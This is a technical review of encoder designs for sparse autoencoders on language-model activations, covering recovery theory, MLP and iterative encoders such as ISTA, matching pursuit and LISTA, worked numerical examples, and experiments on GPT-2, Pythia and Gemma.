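Earlier results that seem to contradict the theorem depend on specific assumptions. Rangamani and co-workers (2018) and Nguyen and co-workers (2019) analyzed shallow autoencoders with the same kind of encoder. They found that one pass can identify the active features with high probability if the codes come from a random distribution and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary.

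O'Neill and colleagues reply that their theorem is about the worst case. It concerns exact recovery of every code with up to K active features, whereas the earlier results allow approximate recovery or a small chance of failure. An encoder that was right on 99% of codes would satisfy the earlier results but still fail to recover the other 1% exactly.

This reply resolves the contradiction, but it also limits what the theorem implies about SAEs in practice. The theorem gives no lower bound on the gap. Under its definition, an encoder fails if it gives a latent a value of 0.99 instead of 1, just as it does if it wrongly leaves the latent off, although the second error matters far more to someone reading the code. A language model may also rarely produce the combinations on which a trained encoder does badly.

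### Features that are present or absent

A result from 2026 concerns whether a feature is present, and not how strong it is. Vafaii and colleagues assume that each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, and that the activation contains random noise:

x = Dz + ε

Each zᵢ is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and ε is Gaussian noise. The noise can make it impossible to tell which features are on, so even ideal inference gives only the exact posterior, the probability that a feature is on given the activation.

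In most one-pass encoders, each latent's value depends on a single projection of the activation, w·x + c. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if at least one other atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to a latent's atom, no function of a single projection, however complicated, equals that latent's exact posterior for every activation. In almost every dictionary, this applies to all the latents.

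With two atoms, the reason is visible in the gradient of the log-odds of feature 1, which is the direction in activation space along which the evidence for that feature grows fastest:

d₁ + [P(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 1, x) − P(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 0, x)] d₂

A function of w·x changes only along w, so its gradient always lies along that line. The bracket above depends on x. If the activation makes it clear whether feature 2 is on, the bracket is close to zero and the gradient points along d₁. If feature 2 is in doubt and the two atoms have a positive dot product, the bracket is negative and the gradient turns away from d₂. The best direction for detecting feature 1 therefore changes from one activation to the next, while an encoder row is fixed. Unlike the rank argument, this proof works even when there are as many dimensions as atoms. The row (0, 1.25) separated a from b perfectly without noise, but it can't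 give the exact posterior when there is noise.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, so its atom is (2, 3). A sprinkler wets only the lawn, so its atom is (2, 0). Each has a 10% chance of being active. Suppose the lawn's wetness is 2, as expected from either cause alone. If the roof's wetness is 1.5, halfway between its dry value of 0 and its rain value of 3, the exact probability is 29.2% for each cause. If the roof's wetness is 3, the probability of rain rises to 96.1%. The sprinkler's falls to 3.3%, even though the lawn is just as wet, because rain now explains the water on it.

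They then fitted the best possible single-projection encoder to this problem. The encoder's row for the sprinkler had a positive weight on the lawn and a smaller negative weight on the roof, so a wet roof lowered the sprinkler's probability. But one fixed row couldn't lower it by the right amount for every observation. It gave 13.9% for the first observation, which was too low, and 6.4% for the second, which was too high. Averaged over all observations, the encoder's KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.0216 nats, compared with 0.0085 for BeFOND, an iterative method. Both figures are small, so the encoder's unavoidable error is modest on average in this example.

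The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, Gated encoders with shared directions, and BatchTopK once it uses a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. This dependence has some of the effect of explaining away. In the two-atom example with k = 1, latent b doesn't fire because latent a has a higher score. But with a larger k, latents with false scores can still fire, so TopK's codes can be wrong even though the proposition doesn't apply.

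### Experiments with known features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data, where they could separate inference from dictionary learning. In the basic setup, each activation had 8 dimensions and was the sum of 3 features out of 16. They compared an ordinary SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the latents. A hidden unit can detect one feature, and the next layer can subtract that feature's interference from other latents only when the unit is active.

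Two other methods computed the code by optimization. Sparse coding optimized the code and the dictionary together by gradient descent, while inference-time optimization kept an existing dictionary fixed and optimized only the code for each input. The main score was a version of the MCC that correlates the values of latents and true features instead of comparing their directions, so the encoder affects the score.

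To test the encoder's capacity directly, O'Neill and colleagues trained the SAE encoder and MLPs of several widths to predict the true codes, with no dictionary to learn. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units finished about 0.1 higher in MCC than the SAE encoder. The wider MLPs learned in fewer steps, but all widths needed about the same total computation to pass the SAE encoder's final score. The gap was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, and 200 dimensions. A linear map with a single nonlinearity therefore falls short even when trained on the true codes, which a real SAE never has.

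Next, they fixed the dictionary to the true atoms and trained each encoder to reconstruct the activations. MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and a hidden layer of 32 units did about as well as one of 256. Inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest. Part of its lead may come from a sparsity penalty in its objective, since the two encoders, as the paper describes them, minimized only the squared error. The result still agrees with older work on sparse coding. Nelson and colleagues point out that Gregor and LeCun found in 2010 that near-linear encoders were not expressive enough for a fixed dictionary.

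A real SAE has to learn the dictionary and the encoder together, with neither the true dictionary nor the true codes known. Under these conditions, the MLP's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's, and inference-time optimization was no better than either. Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than all three. The MLP and sparse coding both matched the true dictionary atoms about 10% better than the SAE did, so the MLP improved the dictionary more than the codes. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of features, dimensions and active features, sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every case, while the MLP and the SAE were roughly equal. Sparse coding's lead was greatest where theory predicts that the true code is recoverable, as one would expect if amortization were the cause.

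This last comparison gives sparse coding an advantage it wouldn't have on a language model. O'Neill and colleagues used only 2,048 samples, half for training and half for testing. An encoder trained on 1,024 examples has to generalize to new ones, while sparse coding optimizes a separate code for each test example. Some of the gap may come from the shortage of data, which is seldom a problem for SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of activations. The true strengths also came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. An encoder ending in a ReLU can't output negative values, which lowers its score for a reason unrelated to amortization.

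Sparse coding was still the best method on more realistic data, but its lead narrowed. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the experiments with a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are common and strong and most are rare and weak. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. However, their version of sparse coding was basic. Least angle regression, a standard algorithm for the same problem, recovered both codes and atoms considerably better, so the main experiments probably understate what iterative inference can do.

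### GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each had 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions, and all used the same L1 penalty. The first was an ordinary SAE, whose encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU. The second had an MLP encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third replaced the encoder with a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which ran for 100 steps on each batch. The LCA is an iterative method in which active latents suppress others with similar atoms.

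The automated interpretation test used 500 latents chosen at random from each model. GPT-4o described each latent based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output tokens that its atom promotes or suppresses most. The F1 score was calculated on at least ten new examples per latent.

| Encoder | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map and ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
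| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had a lower error than the linear one and used fewer active latents. It was also much larger, with 149 million weights compared with about 13 million for the linear encoder. Nearly all of the MLP's weights are between the hidden layer and the latents. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether a linear encoder with a wider dictionary would have made better use of the extra computation.

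The LCA's results are harder to interpret. It had the highest error, but it used about half as many latents as the others, so the comparison isn't at equal L0. Its L0 of 18.6 also depends on a cutoff, because none of its values were exactly zero and only those above 0.00001 were counted. It had no dead latents, but this means little because a latent that always has some tiny value never counts as dead. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the LCA's low interpretability to poor tuning. Their results are therefore weak evidence against iterative inference on language models.

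The rise in F1 from about 0.6 to 0.83 is the strongest evidence for a deeper encoder, and it was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the test accounts only for variation from the choice of latents. The paper gives one result per encoder, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

Another weakness of the test is that it judged latents by their strongest activations, whereas interference mostly produces weak ones. In the two-atom example, the false signal on latent b is 0.6, while b at full strength gives 1. A latent with a lot of interference can therefore have clean top examples. The score hardly measures the errors that the theorem predicts, so the MLP's advantage may come from something else. O'Neill and colleagues agree that the cause needs investigation and that future tests should sample weaker activations too.

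The scores may differ partly because the two models learned different features. The MLP latents described in the paper include ones for "to" before a verb and "than" in a comparison, which are both common and easy to describe. The SAE latents include one for "first" in the phrase "first come, first served". The paper prints only three examples from each model, so this is weak evidence. Dead latents could also affect the score, because the MLP had about 13,200 living latents and the SAE about 15,000, and the ones that died may have been the hardest to describe.

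The baseline SAE also uses an old design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which ranks last in later comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK and JumpReLU to future work. Those encoders avoid shrinkage without a hidden layer, so the MLP's lead in reconstruction might be smaller against them.

### Other tests of deeper encoders

Klindt and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the original experiment, restate the MLP result but report no new test of it. They suggest that poor inference may also explain why SAEs trained on different models don't always find the same features.

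The closest independent test is *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025). Abraham trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and used TopK, which makes the baseline stronger than a ReLU SAE. The deep versions had one or two extra layers in both the encoder and the decoder. At the same k, an SAE with one extra layer in each reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE. This is unsurprising, since the deeper model can represent everything the shallow one can.

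Abraham compared the interpretability of one shallow and two deep SAEs, each with 24,576 latents and k = 128. In one test, a language model used a description of a latent to predict whether it fired anywhere in a passage. In the other, the model predicted which words it fired on. Both deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the shallow one on the first test and no lower on the second. Neither test showed a jump like the one O'Neill and colleagues found. The number of dead latents increased with depth, so Abraham declined to say which design was more interpretable.

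Adding layers to the decoder makes a latent's effect depend on which other latents are active, so the latent no longer has a fixed direction that researchers can strengthen or remove to steer the model. An MLP encoder avoids this problem when the decoder stays linear, as it does in O'Neill and colleagues' work.

Abraham had also tried their arrangement, with extra layers only in the encoder, but dropped it early because its dead latents responded differently to design changes. As a result, neither study compares an MLP encoder with a TopK encoder using the same linear decoder, though this comparison would test the MLP result most directly.

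## How does an iterative encoder work out a code step by step?

An MLP encoder has to learn from examples which latents should suppress which others. An iterative encoder can compute this from the dictionary, because the overlap between two atoms determines how much one feature adds to the other's score. It usually starts from a code of all zeros. At each step, it corrects the code using the residual

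r = x − Dz

The formulas here leave out the decoder's offset, which an encoder subtracts from the activation before the first step.

### ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes the sparse coding objective

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

For codes without negative values, its update is

z ← max(z + ηDᵀr − ηλ, 0)

where η is the step size. The vector Dᵀr scores each atom by its dot product with the residual. ISTA adds η times these scores to the code, subtracts ηλ from every latent and sets negative results to zero.

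Suppose the atoms are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0), which consists of a alone. With a penalty of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, each step adds half of each atom's score to its coefficient and subtracts 0.05.

| Step | Residual before the step | Scores of a and b | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.6 | (0.45, 0.25) |
| 2 | (0.40, −0.20) | 0.40, 0.08 | (0.60, 0.24) |
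| 3 | (0.26, −0.19) | 0.26, 0 | (0.68, 0.19) |
| 10 | (0.13, 0.00) | 0.13, 0.07 | (0.88, 0) |

The first step makes the same mistake as a one-pass encoder and activates b. By the second step, latent a accounts for much of the activation, so b's score falls from 0.6 to 0.08. Half of 0.08 is less than the 0.05 that ISTA subtracts, so b starts to shrink, and it reaches zero at step 10. The code converges to (0.9, 0). The missing 0.1 is shrinkage from the penalty. (Without the factor of ½ in the objective, the same λ shrinks the latent by only 0.05, which is why the best code in the previous section was 0.95.)

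At the solution, the residual is (0.1, 0). Latent a has a score of 0.1, equal to the penalty, so it stops growing. Latent b has a score of 0.06, which is too low to switch it back on.

Writing out the residual gives the same update in another form:

z ← max(ηDᵀx + (I − ηDᵀD)z − ηλ, 0)

Here I is the identity matrix. The first term is the ordinary one-pass score, and the second makes the latents compete. In the second term's matrix, the entry for two different atoms i and j is −η(dᵢ·dⱼ), which is −0.3 in the example. A value of 0.9 for latent a therefore lowers latent b's next value by 0.27, an effect called explaining away.

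A step that is too large can raise the objective, but this can't happen if the step size is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. That eigenvalue is 1.6 in the example, which allows a step size of up to 0.625. For m atoms of unit length in n dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is at least m/n. The GPT-2 dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues had 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, so this guarantee would require a step size of at most about 0.045. Wide dictionaries can therefore need many small steps.

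### FISTA and the locally competitive algorithm

ISTA is slow partly because each step uses only the current code. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, added momentum. Their algorithm, FISTA, takes the same step as ISTA but starts it from a point y that lies further along the direction of the last change:

yₖ₊₁ = zₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(zₖ − zₖ₋₁)

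tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2, with t₁ = 1

The momentum factor is zero for the second step and 0.28 for the third, then rises toward 1. With momentum, the third step in the example gives (0.70, 0.18) instead of (0.68, 0.19).

Beck and Teboulle proved that after k steps, the gap between the objective and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/k with ISTA and to 1/k² with FISTA. For the example, their bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 after 81 steps of ISTA or 17 of FISTA. These are worst-case figures, and ISTA reaches that gap in five steps. When Beck and Teboulle sharpened a blurred photograph, FISTA had a lower objective after 100 steps than ISTA had after 1,000.

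The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) comes from neuroscience. Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*, gave each latent an internal value u, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and defined the code as the part of u above a threshold. On a computer, with non-negative codes, the LCA repeats

u ← u + α(Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z)

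z ← max(u − λ, 0)

where α is a small rate. The score Dᵀx pushes u up, the −u term makes it decay, and the last term subtracts inhibition from active latents with overlapping atoms. Latents below the threshold have z = 0, so they inhibit nothing. With α = 1, the LCA is the same as ISTA with a step size of 1. In the example, u settles at (1, 0.06), which again gives the code (0.9, 0).

### Matching pursuit

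ISTA, FISTA and the LCA adjust all latents together. Greedy methods instead build the code one atom at a time. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, justify this approach by noting that finding the best expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang (1993) had introduced a year earlier, gives up on the best expansion and repeats four operations:

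1. Compute the score dⱼ·r of every atom.
2. Pick the atom with the highest score.
3. Add that score to the atom's latent.
4. Subtract the score times the atom from the residual.

For the activation (1, 0), matching pursuit picks a with a score of 1. The residual is then zero, so b never becomes active. The code is exactly (1, 0), since no penalty shrinks it.

The original matching pursuit algorithm picks the atom whose score has the largest absolute value, so latents can be negative. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, turned it into an SAE encoder that picks the atom with the largest positive score. The encoder computes scores with the decoder's atoms, so it needs no matrix of its own.

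After each pick, the residual is perpendicular to the chosen atom, and its squared length has fallen by the square of the score. An extra step therefore can't make the reconstruction worse, whereas keeping an extra latent in TopK can.

Costa and colleagues point out that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when every pair of atoms has a small overlap. Matching pursuit can also find the right atoms in some dictionaries with large overlaps, if the large overlaps occur only within small groups of atoms. They found that matching pursuit reconstructed handwritten digits better than four one-pass encoders.

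### When the first pick is wrong

Suppose there is a third atom, c = (0, 1), and the activation is a + c = (1, 1). Atoms a and c each score 1, but b scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 because it partly matches both. Matching pursuit therefore picks b first, although b is not in the sum. The residual is (0.16, −0.12), which has only 2% of the activation's squared length.

The original algorithm next adds a, with a value of 0.16, and then c, with a value of −0.12. The reconstruction is now perfect, but b dominates the code and c has the wrong sign. The version that accepts only positive scores stops after adding a, leaving a small error.

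Picking atoms more carefully wouldn't solve this problem, because the activation is also exactly 1.25b + 0.25a. This code uses two latents, just like the true one, so neither reconstruction error nor the number of active latents can single out the true code. An L1 penalty favors the wrong code, because its latents add up to 1.5 instead of 2. ISTA with a penalty of 0.1 converges to 0.19a + 1.19b and leaves c at zero.

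Greedy selection can also fail when the right code is unique. Suppose the atoms are a = (1, 0, 0), c = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), where the last number is rounded. No atom is a combination of the other two, so a + c is the only code that reconstructs (1, 1, 0) exactly. But matching pursuit picks b first, because b has a score of 1.2 while a and c each have a score of 1. If it is limited to two steps, it leaves out a or c, and about 24% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained. ISTA with a penalty of 0.1 does better, converging to 0.86 for both a and c and only 0.07 for b, because it can reduce b as the other two grow.

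### Refitting the chosen atoms

Matching pursuit sets each latent when it picks the corresponding atom, without adjusting the earlier ones. If the dictionary has only a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the original algorithm never finishes coding (1, 1). It alternates between the two atoms, and each pick after the first shrinks the residual to 60% of its previous length.

Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) solved this with *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. The algorithm picks atoms in the same way, but after each pick it recalculates the values of all the chosen latents:

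z ← the code that minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² using only the atoms chosen so far

The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never needs to pick one twice. It codes (1, 1) in two steps, as 1.25b + 0.25a. In the three-dimensional example, it also starts with b, but after three picks the refit sets b's coefficient to zero and recovers a + c. But it can't remove an atom from the chosen set, so with only two picks it would still use b.

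The refit takes more computation per step but may save steps. Pati and colleagues compared the methods on a dictionary of 351 wavelets. For one signal, the orthogonal version took three to eight times as much computation as plain matching pursuit to reach a given error. For another, an exact combination of three atoms, the orthogonal version finished in three steps, and plain matching pursuit took about 20 times as much computation.

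Gradient pursuit, from Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, is a compromise. After each pick, it moves all the chosen latents together in the direction that reduces the error fastest, instead of solving for their best values. If C contains the chosen atoms as columns and g = Cᵀr holds their scores, the update is

z ← z + (‖g‖² / ‖Cg‖²) g

applied to the chosen latents only. The fraction is the step length that reduces the error most in that direction. One step generally leaves some error that a full refit would remove. *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions*, an earlier paper by Blumensath and Davies, describes a version that uses conjugate directions, which take the previous moves into account. It gives the same result as orthogonal matching pursuit.

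### The cost of a step

With m latents and n dimensions, a one-pass encoder needs about mn multiplications to compute its scores. An iterative encoder needs about that many at each step to compare the residual with every atom.

| Method | What changes in a step | Work per step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA, FISTA, LCA | all latents | about one or two one-pass encodings | often dozens or more |
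| Matching pursuit | one latent | about one one-pass encoding | at least one per active latent |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | all chosen latents | the same, plus a least-squares refit | one per active latent |
| Gradient pursuit | all chosen latents | the same, plus one gradient step | about one per active latent |

A greedy encoder therefore needs at least 64 times as much computation as a one-pass encoder to produce a code with 64 active latents. The steps must also run in series, because each pick depends on the residual left by the previous one. A graphics processor can encode many tokens in parallel, but it still has to make the picks for each token one at a time. This is one reason orthogonal matching pursuit was so much slower than a trained encoder in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

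Storing the overlaps between all pairs of atoms reduces the computation in each step. When matching pursuit adds an atom, each other atom's score falls by the added atom's value times the overlap between the two, so updating the scores takes m multiplications instead of mn. Coordinate descent, another sparse coding method, uses the same shortcut and changes only the latent furthest from its best value given the others at each step. With 65,536 latents, however, there are 4.3 billion overlaps, which take up about 17 gigabytes of memory at four bytes each, and they change whenever training updates the dictionary.

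### Unrolling and LISTA

Stopping ISTA after a few steps saves computation but gives a poor code. In the first example, three steps leave latent b at 0.19. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept the small number of steps and trained the matrices to make the final code as accurate as possible. They called the result learned ISTA, or LISTA:

z₀ = h(Wₑx)

zₜ = h(Wₑx + Szₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

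The function h shrinks each latent by its own threshold θ. ISTA computes Wₑ = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ from the dictionary. LISTA can start from these values or random ones, and then learns all three by gradient descent.

Learning can help because the encoder only has to work on the kind of data it was trained on. Moreau and Bruna (2016) note that ISTA and FISTA ignore the distribution of the inputs and the structure of the problem. But by specializing, LISTA loses ISTA's guarantee, so it may not approach the best code if it runs for more steps than it did in training.

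Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with a fixed dictionary of 400 atoms. They measured error as the squared distance between LISTA's code and the optimal code. A one-pass encoder had an error of 4.82, which fell to 2.45 with one extra step, 2.12 with three and 1.62 with seven. FISTA needed 35 steps to match the error LISTA reached with one. These errors are averages over patches like those used in training, so they don't show how LISTA would perform on other kinds of data.

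The matrix S has m² entries, which is a problem for SAEs. For the GPT-2 dictionaries above, S would have 285 million entries, compared with 13 million in Wₑ. Gregor and LeCun found that they could remove about 80% of the entries of S with a moderate loss of accuracy. In a one-step version, the error rose from about 1.6 to 2.0. Another option is to compute S from smaller matrices, as S = I − WₑD. *Algorithm Unrolling*, a review by Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), cites theoretical work suggesting that the best S approaches a coupled form of this kind in later layers. The layers can share one set of matrices, as in the original LISTA, or each can have its own.

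### How gradients pass through the steps

For training, the steps act as layers of a network. Backpropagation starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the final code and works back through the steps. At each step, the gradient passes unchanged through active latents, where h has a slope of 1, and stops at inactive ones, where the slope is 0. Multiplying the result by the transpose of S gives the gradient for the previous code. When all steps share the same matrices, the gradient for each matrix is the sum of its gradients from every step.

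A latent that ends at zero can therefore still receive a gradient from the reconstruction error, unlike in a one-pass ReLU or TopK encoder. In the ISTA example, latent b is active for nine steps and lowers latent a throughout, so b's weights affect the final value of a.

The loss can take several forms. Gregor and LeCun first computed the optimal codes by coordinate descent and trained LISTA to predict them. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) trained a LISTA encoder and its decoder at the same time. It computed target codes with FISTA, starting from the encoder's prediction and penalizing codes that moved far from that prediction. One can also train an SAE's unrolled encoder directly on the reconstruction error, without target codes.

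### What unrolling does for the dictionary

If each step uses the dictionary itself instead of free matrices, the dictionary affects the reconstruction both through the decoder and through the code that the encoder computes. Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *PUDLE*, asked whether training should take both into account. They compared three gradients for the dictionary after t steps of ISTA:

- The decoder gradient treats the code as fixed.
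- The full gradient passes through both encoder and decoder, and uses the squared error plus the L1 penalty.
- The squared-error gradient also passes through both, but leaves the penalty out of the loss.

They measured each gradient's error against the gradient that training would use if ISTA had run to convergence. They proved that ISTA finds the right set of active latents for its objective after finitely many steps, and that the error in the code then shrinks at least as fast as ρᵗ, for some ρ below 1. Leaving out constants, the decoder gradient's error after t steps is at most ρᵗ, and the full gradient's is at most tρ²ᵗ⁻¹.

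The full gradient is more accurate because the objective is nearly flat around the best code. A small error in the code shifts the decoder gradient by a proportional amount. Backpropagating through the encoder adds a term for how the code would change with the dictionary, and this term cancels most of the shift. In the ISTA example, the distance from 0.9 halves at each step once b is off, so ρ is 0.5. The two bounds are then equal after one or two steps, but after ten steps the full gradient's bound is about 50 times smaller.

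The squared-error gradient does not converge to the reference, but Tolooshams and Ba found that it was better for recovering the dictionary that generated the data. The reference is biased because the penalty shrinks the codes and training adjusts the atoms to compensate. Reducing the penalty from one step to the next removes this bias.

These results favor training through the encoder, but they apply most clearly to long unrolled encoders. They assume that ISTA's set of active latents has stopped changing, which took ten steps even with two atoms. An encoder that runs for only two or three steps may stop before then. The theory also requires the encoder to use the decoder's atoms, so it doesn't cover a LISTA encoder with freely learned matrices.

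## What changes when a trained dictionary is kept and only its encoder is replaced?

An SAE's encoder shapes the dictionary during training and afterwards determines which atoms represent each new activation. Comparing two complete SAEs mixes these effects. Inference-time optimization isolates the second by replacing the encoder with an iterative algorithm while keeping the atoms fixed, so any change in the code comes from inference alone.

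### Gradient pursuit on a trained dictionary

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained ReLU SAEs with different L1 penalties on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. They then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a version of gradient pursuit that allows only non-negative values. Gradient pursuit picks one atom at a time and adjusts the values of those it has already picked. They could choose any L0 for any dictionary with this method, so they could compare it with the original encoders at equal sparsity.

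Each reconstruction was put back into the language model to measure how much of the loss it recovered. At the same L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders did. The pattern was similar at other sites and in larger models. With a random dictionary of the same size, gradient pursuit did very badly, so a stronger algorithm can't make up for meaningless atoms.

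Gradient pursuit consistently beat two partial replacements that corrected only the latents' values. One kept the encoder's k strongest latents and refitted their values, and the other learned a rescaling to correct the shrinkage that ReLU SAEs suffer from. More accurate values therefore can't fully explain gradient pursuit's advantage, and it must also have chosen latents that served the reconstruction better.

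Part of gradient pursuit's lead may still be specific to ReLU. A ReLU encoder gives many latents small values that count toward L0 but add little to the reconstruction, whereas gradient pursuit rarely activates a latent weakly. At an L0 of 40, the ReLU code may therefore have far fewer than 40 latents that contribute much to the reconstruction. JumpReLU and TopK encoders remove many of these small values, so replacing those encoders with gradient pursuit might bring a smaller gain.

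In the same test, the best dictionary at every sparsity came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, not from the sparsest one, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer latents. A similar effect appeared with the original encoder when only its k largest values were kept. At an L0 of 20, an SAE trained with about 100 active latents did better than one trained for 20. A likely reason is that the denser SAE had a weaker L1 penalty, which distorts the atoms less. If so, the finding may not apply to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

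The researchers inspected only a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods. For one interpretable latent, the encoder and gradient pursuit mostly produced strong activations in the same places, but their weak activations hardly overlapped. Either method's weak activations could be correct, or they could be noise. The researchers did not recommend replacing encoders in practice until someone had compared the interpretability of the two methods' codes more carefully.

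### Correcting the encoder's code

A gain in loss recovered does not show whether absorption or dead latents have changed. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* examines these faults, along with dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, and feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. Sun, Wang and Hu found that making the code sparser usually worsened several of these faults at once. They attribute this to amortized inference, because one encoder has to serve every input under a single sparsity budget and can lower the average loss by sacrificing rare concepts.

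One experiment compared three inference methods that shared the same decoder. Fully amortized inference uses the encoder's code as it is. Semi-amortized inference improves that code with a few steps of ISTA, and non-amortized inference solves the sparse coding problem from scratch for each activation. The penalty λ was tuned so that the codes had similar density. Semi-amortized and non-amortized inference both considerably reduced the faults seen with fully amortized inference.

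A few correction steps can greatly improve the reconstruction and still leave the wrong latents on. In the earlier example, the atoms are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is a alone. A ReLU encoder that uses the atoms as rows returns (1, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.36. One ISTA step, with a step size of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, changes the code to (0.77, 0.25) and cuts the error to 0.046. But the latent for b, which should be zero, doesn't reach zero until the eighth step.

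The figures below come from a third-party summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, so they are less certain than figures from the paper itself. Splitting is the increase in a classifier's F1 when it can use two latents for a concept instead of one. The absorption rate measures how often related latents fire while the main latent for a concept is off. It differs from the absorption score in SAEBench.

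| Model and SAE | Inference | Normalized squared error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | encoder only | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-160M, LocA-SAE | separate encoders for groups of latents | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | encoder only | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
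| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The TopK baseline on Pythia is too poor to support a conclusion about amortization. Its error is above 1, which means that it reconstructed activations worse than a constant vector would have. The Gemma SAE's error was 0.341. Something must have been wrong with the Pythia encoder's training, scaling or evaluation.

A scaling fault alone could produce an error this large. If every reconstruction had exactly the right direction but was 2.2 times too long, the squared error would be about 1.5 times the activations' squared length. ISTA would correct most of that in a few steps, and so would dividing every code by 2.2. Without a rescaling control like Google DeepMind's, the fall from 1.499 to 0.087 can't show that the encoder had picked the wrong latents.

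The JumpReLU baseline on Gemma is more credible, and there ISTA reduced the error by 31%. The number of dead latents hardly changed. The absorption rate fell from 92% to zero, but this is hard to interpret because the rate counts only cases in which the main latent is off. A code that kept the main latent weakly active everywhere would also score zero. Ruling this out would require looking at the individual latents.

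Reducing the number of dead latents is also only a limited benefit. ISTA compares every atom with the residual, so it can activate a latent that the original encoder never does. But the reconstruction error updates an atom during training only when its latent is active. If the decoder stays fixed, a revived latent therefore uses an atom that received little training and may not correspond to any feature.

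More ISTA steps helped the reconstruction far more than the features. On a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 steps reduced the reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, while the absorption rate went from 0.110 to 0.121. Neither setting left any dead latents.

### Where absorption comes from

Better inference can remove absorption only if the encoder causes it, not if it is built into the dictionary. Suppose the "starts with S" latent has the atom (1, 0), and the rest of the meaning of "short" lies along (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, its atom is (0.71, 0.71), and that latent alone reconstructs the activation with a value of 1.41. No other combination of these two atoms reconstructs it exactly, so even perfect inference would leave the "starts with S" latent off.

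If the atom for "short" were still (0, 1), exact reconstruction would need both latents. But the encoder might have learned to turn off "starts with S" on that token, in which case ISTA could turn it back on. Absorption fell less on Pythia, from 0.225 to 0.134, which would fit a mixture of the two faults, although the poor baseline makes this uncertain.

In Sun, Wang and Hu's experiments, the average amortization gap shrank during training while splitting and absorption got worse. Late in training, one ReLU SAE had 35% dead latents, a splitting measure of 0.50 and an absorption rate of 92%. The researchers rightly conclude that a smaller gap doesn't make features more meaningful, because the gap measures only reconstruction and sparsity. The result also makes it harder to blame amortization for these faults. If they arose because the encoder fell short of the best sparse code, they should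 have eased as it got closer. The sparsity objective rewards absorption, so an encoder that minimizes it better will not avoid absorption.

### Separate encoders for groups of latents

Running ISTA on every token takes a lot of compute, so Sun, Wang and Hu also designed the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE), a compromise that encodes each token in one pass. It sorts the latents of a trained SAE into groups and gives each group its own encoder and its own limit on active latents. The groups share one decoder.

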